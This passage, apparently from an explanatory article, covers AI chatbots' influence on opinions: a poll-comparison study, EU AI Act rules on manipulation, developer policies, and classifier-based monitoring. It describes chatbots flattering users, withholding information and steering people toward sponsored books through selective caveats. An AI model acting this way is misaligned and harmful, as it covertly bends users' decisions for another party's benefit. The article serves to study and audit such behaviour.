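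The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, energy, voting and the behaviour of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 people in the US. About three-quarters discussed some of the proposals with one of six language models, which had no instructions to persuade. The rest chatted with a model about travel.

Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it after conversations with the models. The researchers found no such pattern among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects on opinion, although participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

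Deliberation narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while conversations with the models left it almost unchanged. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after the conversations, though the increase was not significantly larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

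Averages can hide this kind of flattery. Suppose average support for a proposal is 5 out of 10 both before and after deliberation. A chatbot that agreed with everyone could have raised supporters' ratings by a point and lowered opponents' ratings by a point without changing the average.

The comparison cannot settle the cardiologist case, because nobody has held a deliberative poll on whether this user should take the drug. Even on public policy, the experts who prepare the briefing materials have to choose what to include. Polls also go out of date, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration. It might also be legitimate for a chatbot with better information than the briefing to move people in a different direction.

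Hewitt and colleagues advise against using the benchmark as a training target. A developer who rewarded a model for matching the polls would teach it which opinions people should reach, and the model might use any method that led people to those opinions.

### Where EU law draws the line

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act combines several of these ideas. The ban applies only if four conditions hold:

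- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) explain how the Commission interprets these conditions. They are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

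The guidelines exempt "lawful persuasion", which can appeal to emotions as well as reason. To qualify, a system should explain its objectives, give relevant and accurate information, and help people evaluate it. Manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* takes this to mean that an emotional appeal falls outside the ban if the system is transparent and accurate. The kind of appeal therefore matters little, unless it uses subliminal techniques. Even those can be acceptable if someone knowingly agrees to them, for example to learn a language faster.

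Accuracy is not a complete defence, because the guidelines adopt a principle from EU consumer law that true information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive behind that principle with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), so the guidelines may eventually need a new reference. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so a company could break the law even if its sales pitch passed a disclosure test.

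The prohibition can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The guidelines note that a system can learn manipulative techniques from training data or human feedback, but they exempt incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the makers of general-purpose systems must also build in safeguards against prohibited uses. Regulators can therefore ask what a company did to prevent manipulation, which is easier to establish than a chatbot's intent.

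Harm is the hardest condition to meet. The chatbots in the book experiment would almost certainly fall outside the ban, because an unwanted novel is not a significant harm. In the sales case, a drug with dangerous side effects could meet the condition, but a harmless drug that wasted some of the user's money probably would not. EU consumer law does not require significant harm, so it might still prohibit the pitch.

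A ban without the harm condition would cover a very wide range of behaviour. Sunstein (2023), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, argues that the law rarely polices manipulation because it takes so many forms and because free markets and free speech make it hard to regulate. He thinks the case for legal action strengthens as the manipulator's motives become more selfish and as attempts to bypass people's judgement succeed more often.

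### What developers tell their models

Developers write their own rules, which can prohibit manipulation that the law permits. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The February 2025 version prohibited them from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including by hiding relevant facts or using selective emphasis. It also warned against withholding information that would materially change what a user believes. The paid chatbot breaks that rule by not disclosing its data.

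The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude permits appeals to emotion and self-interest only when they are accurate and relevant, and it rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It also includes a version of the disclosure test, in which Claude should suspect that something has gone wrong if it would be uncomfortable revealing how it is influencing someone. This test avoids the difficulty in the book experiment because it does not depend on whether users can resist the influence once they know about it. But it relies on Claude to judge itself honestly.

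Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is instead used to decide when a model has become dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Its September 2025 version set a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covered models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. A model could produce many manipulative replies without reaching that threshold.

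| | Kind of appeal | Accuracy and relevance | Concealment | Intent | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and guidelines | Matters mainly for subliminal techniques | Yes | Usually, but open techniques can count | Not required | Significant harm required |
| Model Spec (February 2025) | No | Yes, including omissions | Yes | Partly, through the idea of an agenda | Not required |
| Claude's constitution (January 2026) | Emotional appeals allowed with conditions | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not required |
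| Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | No | No | No | Concerned with misuse | Severe harm at scale |

The companies revise these documents, so later versions may distinguish persuasion from manipulation differently. None of the versions described here treats an appeal to authority, fear or popularity as manipulative in itself.

### What labels can still do

Labels can help reviewers choose which replies to read. El-Sayed and colleagues include prompting a model to classify manipulation among their suggested safeguards. If manipulation were rare, most of the classifier's flags would be false alarms, so a flag should lead to an investigation rather than an automatic block. Reviewers also need to read some replies at random to learn what the classifier misses. If 2 percent of replies are manipulative, reading 50 random replies a day for a month would turn up about 30 manipulative ones.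 If the classifier had flagged only 24 of those, reviewers could estimate that it misses about a fifth and look for what the other six had in common.

Labels can also point reviewers to facts to check, such as the stock records behind an appeal to scarcity. Labels are more informative when testers compare how often each one appears under different incentives. A chatbot that adds a caution to 40 percent of its book descriptions may simply be careful. But if it adds one to 10 percent of the descriptions of sponsored books and 65 percent of the others, and the sponsored books are no better, it is steering people toward the sponsored books.

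Once other evidence has established that a chatbot is steering people, labels can help explain how. Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbots' tactics into 11 types. The chatbot told to persuade heavily praised nearly every sponsored book, but the tactics most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the alternatives and describing them flatly. This is only an association, because the chatbots adapted their tactics to each conversation. Still, a pattern such as adding caveats only to books without a sponsor is more useful than a complaint that the chatbot sounds manipulative, because an auditor can allege it specifically and a developer can check for it and change it.
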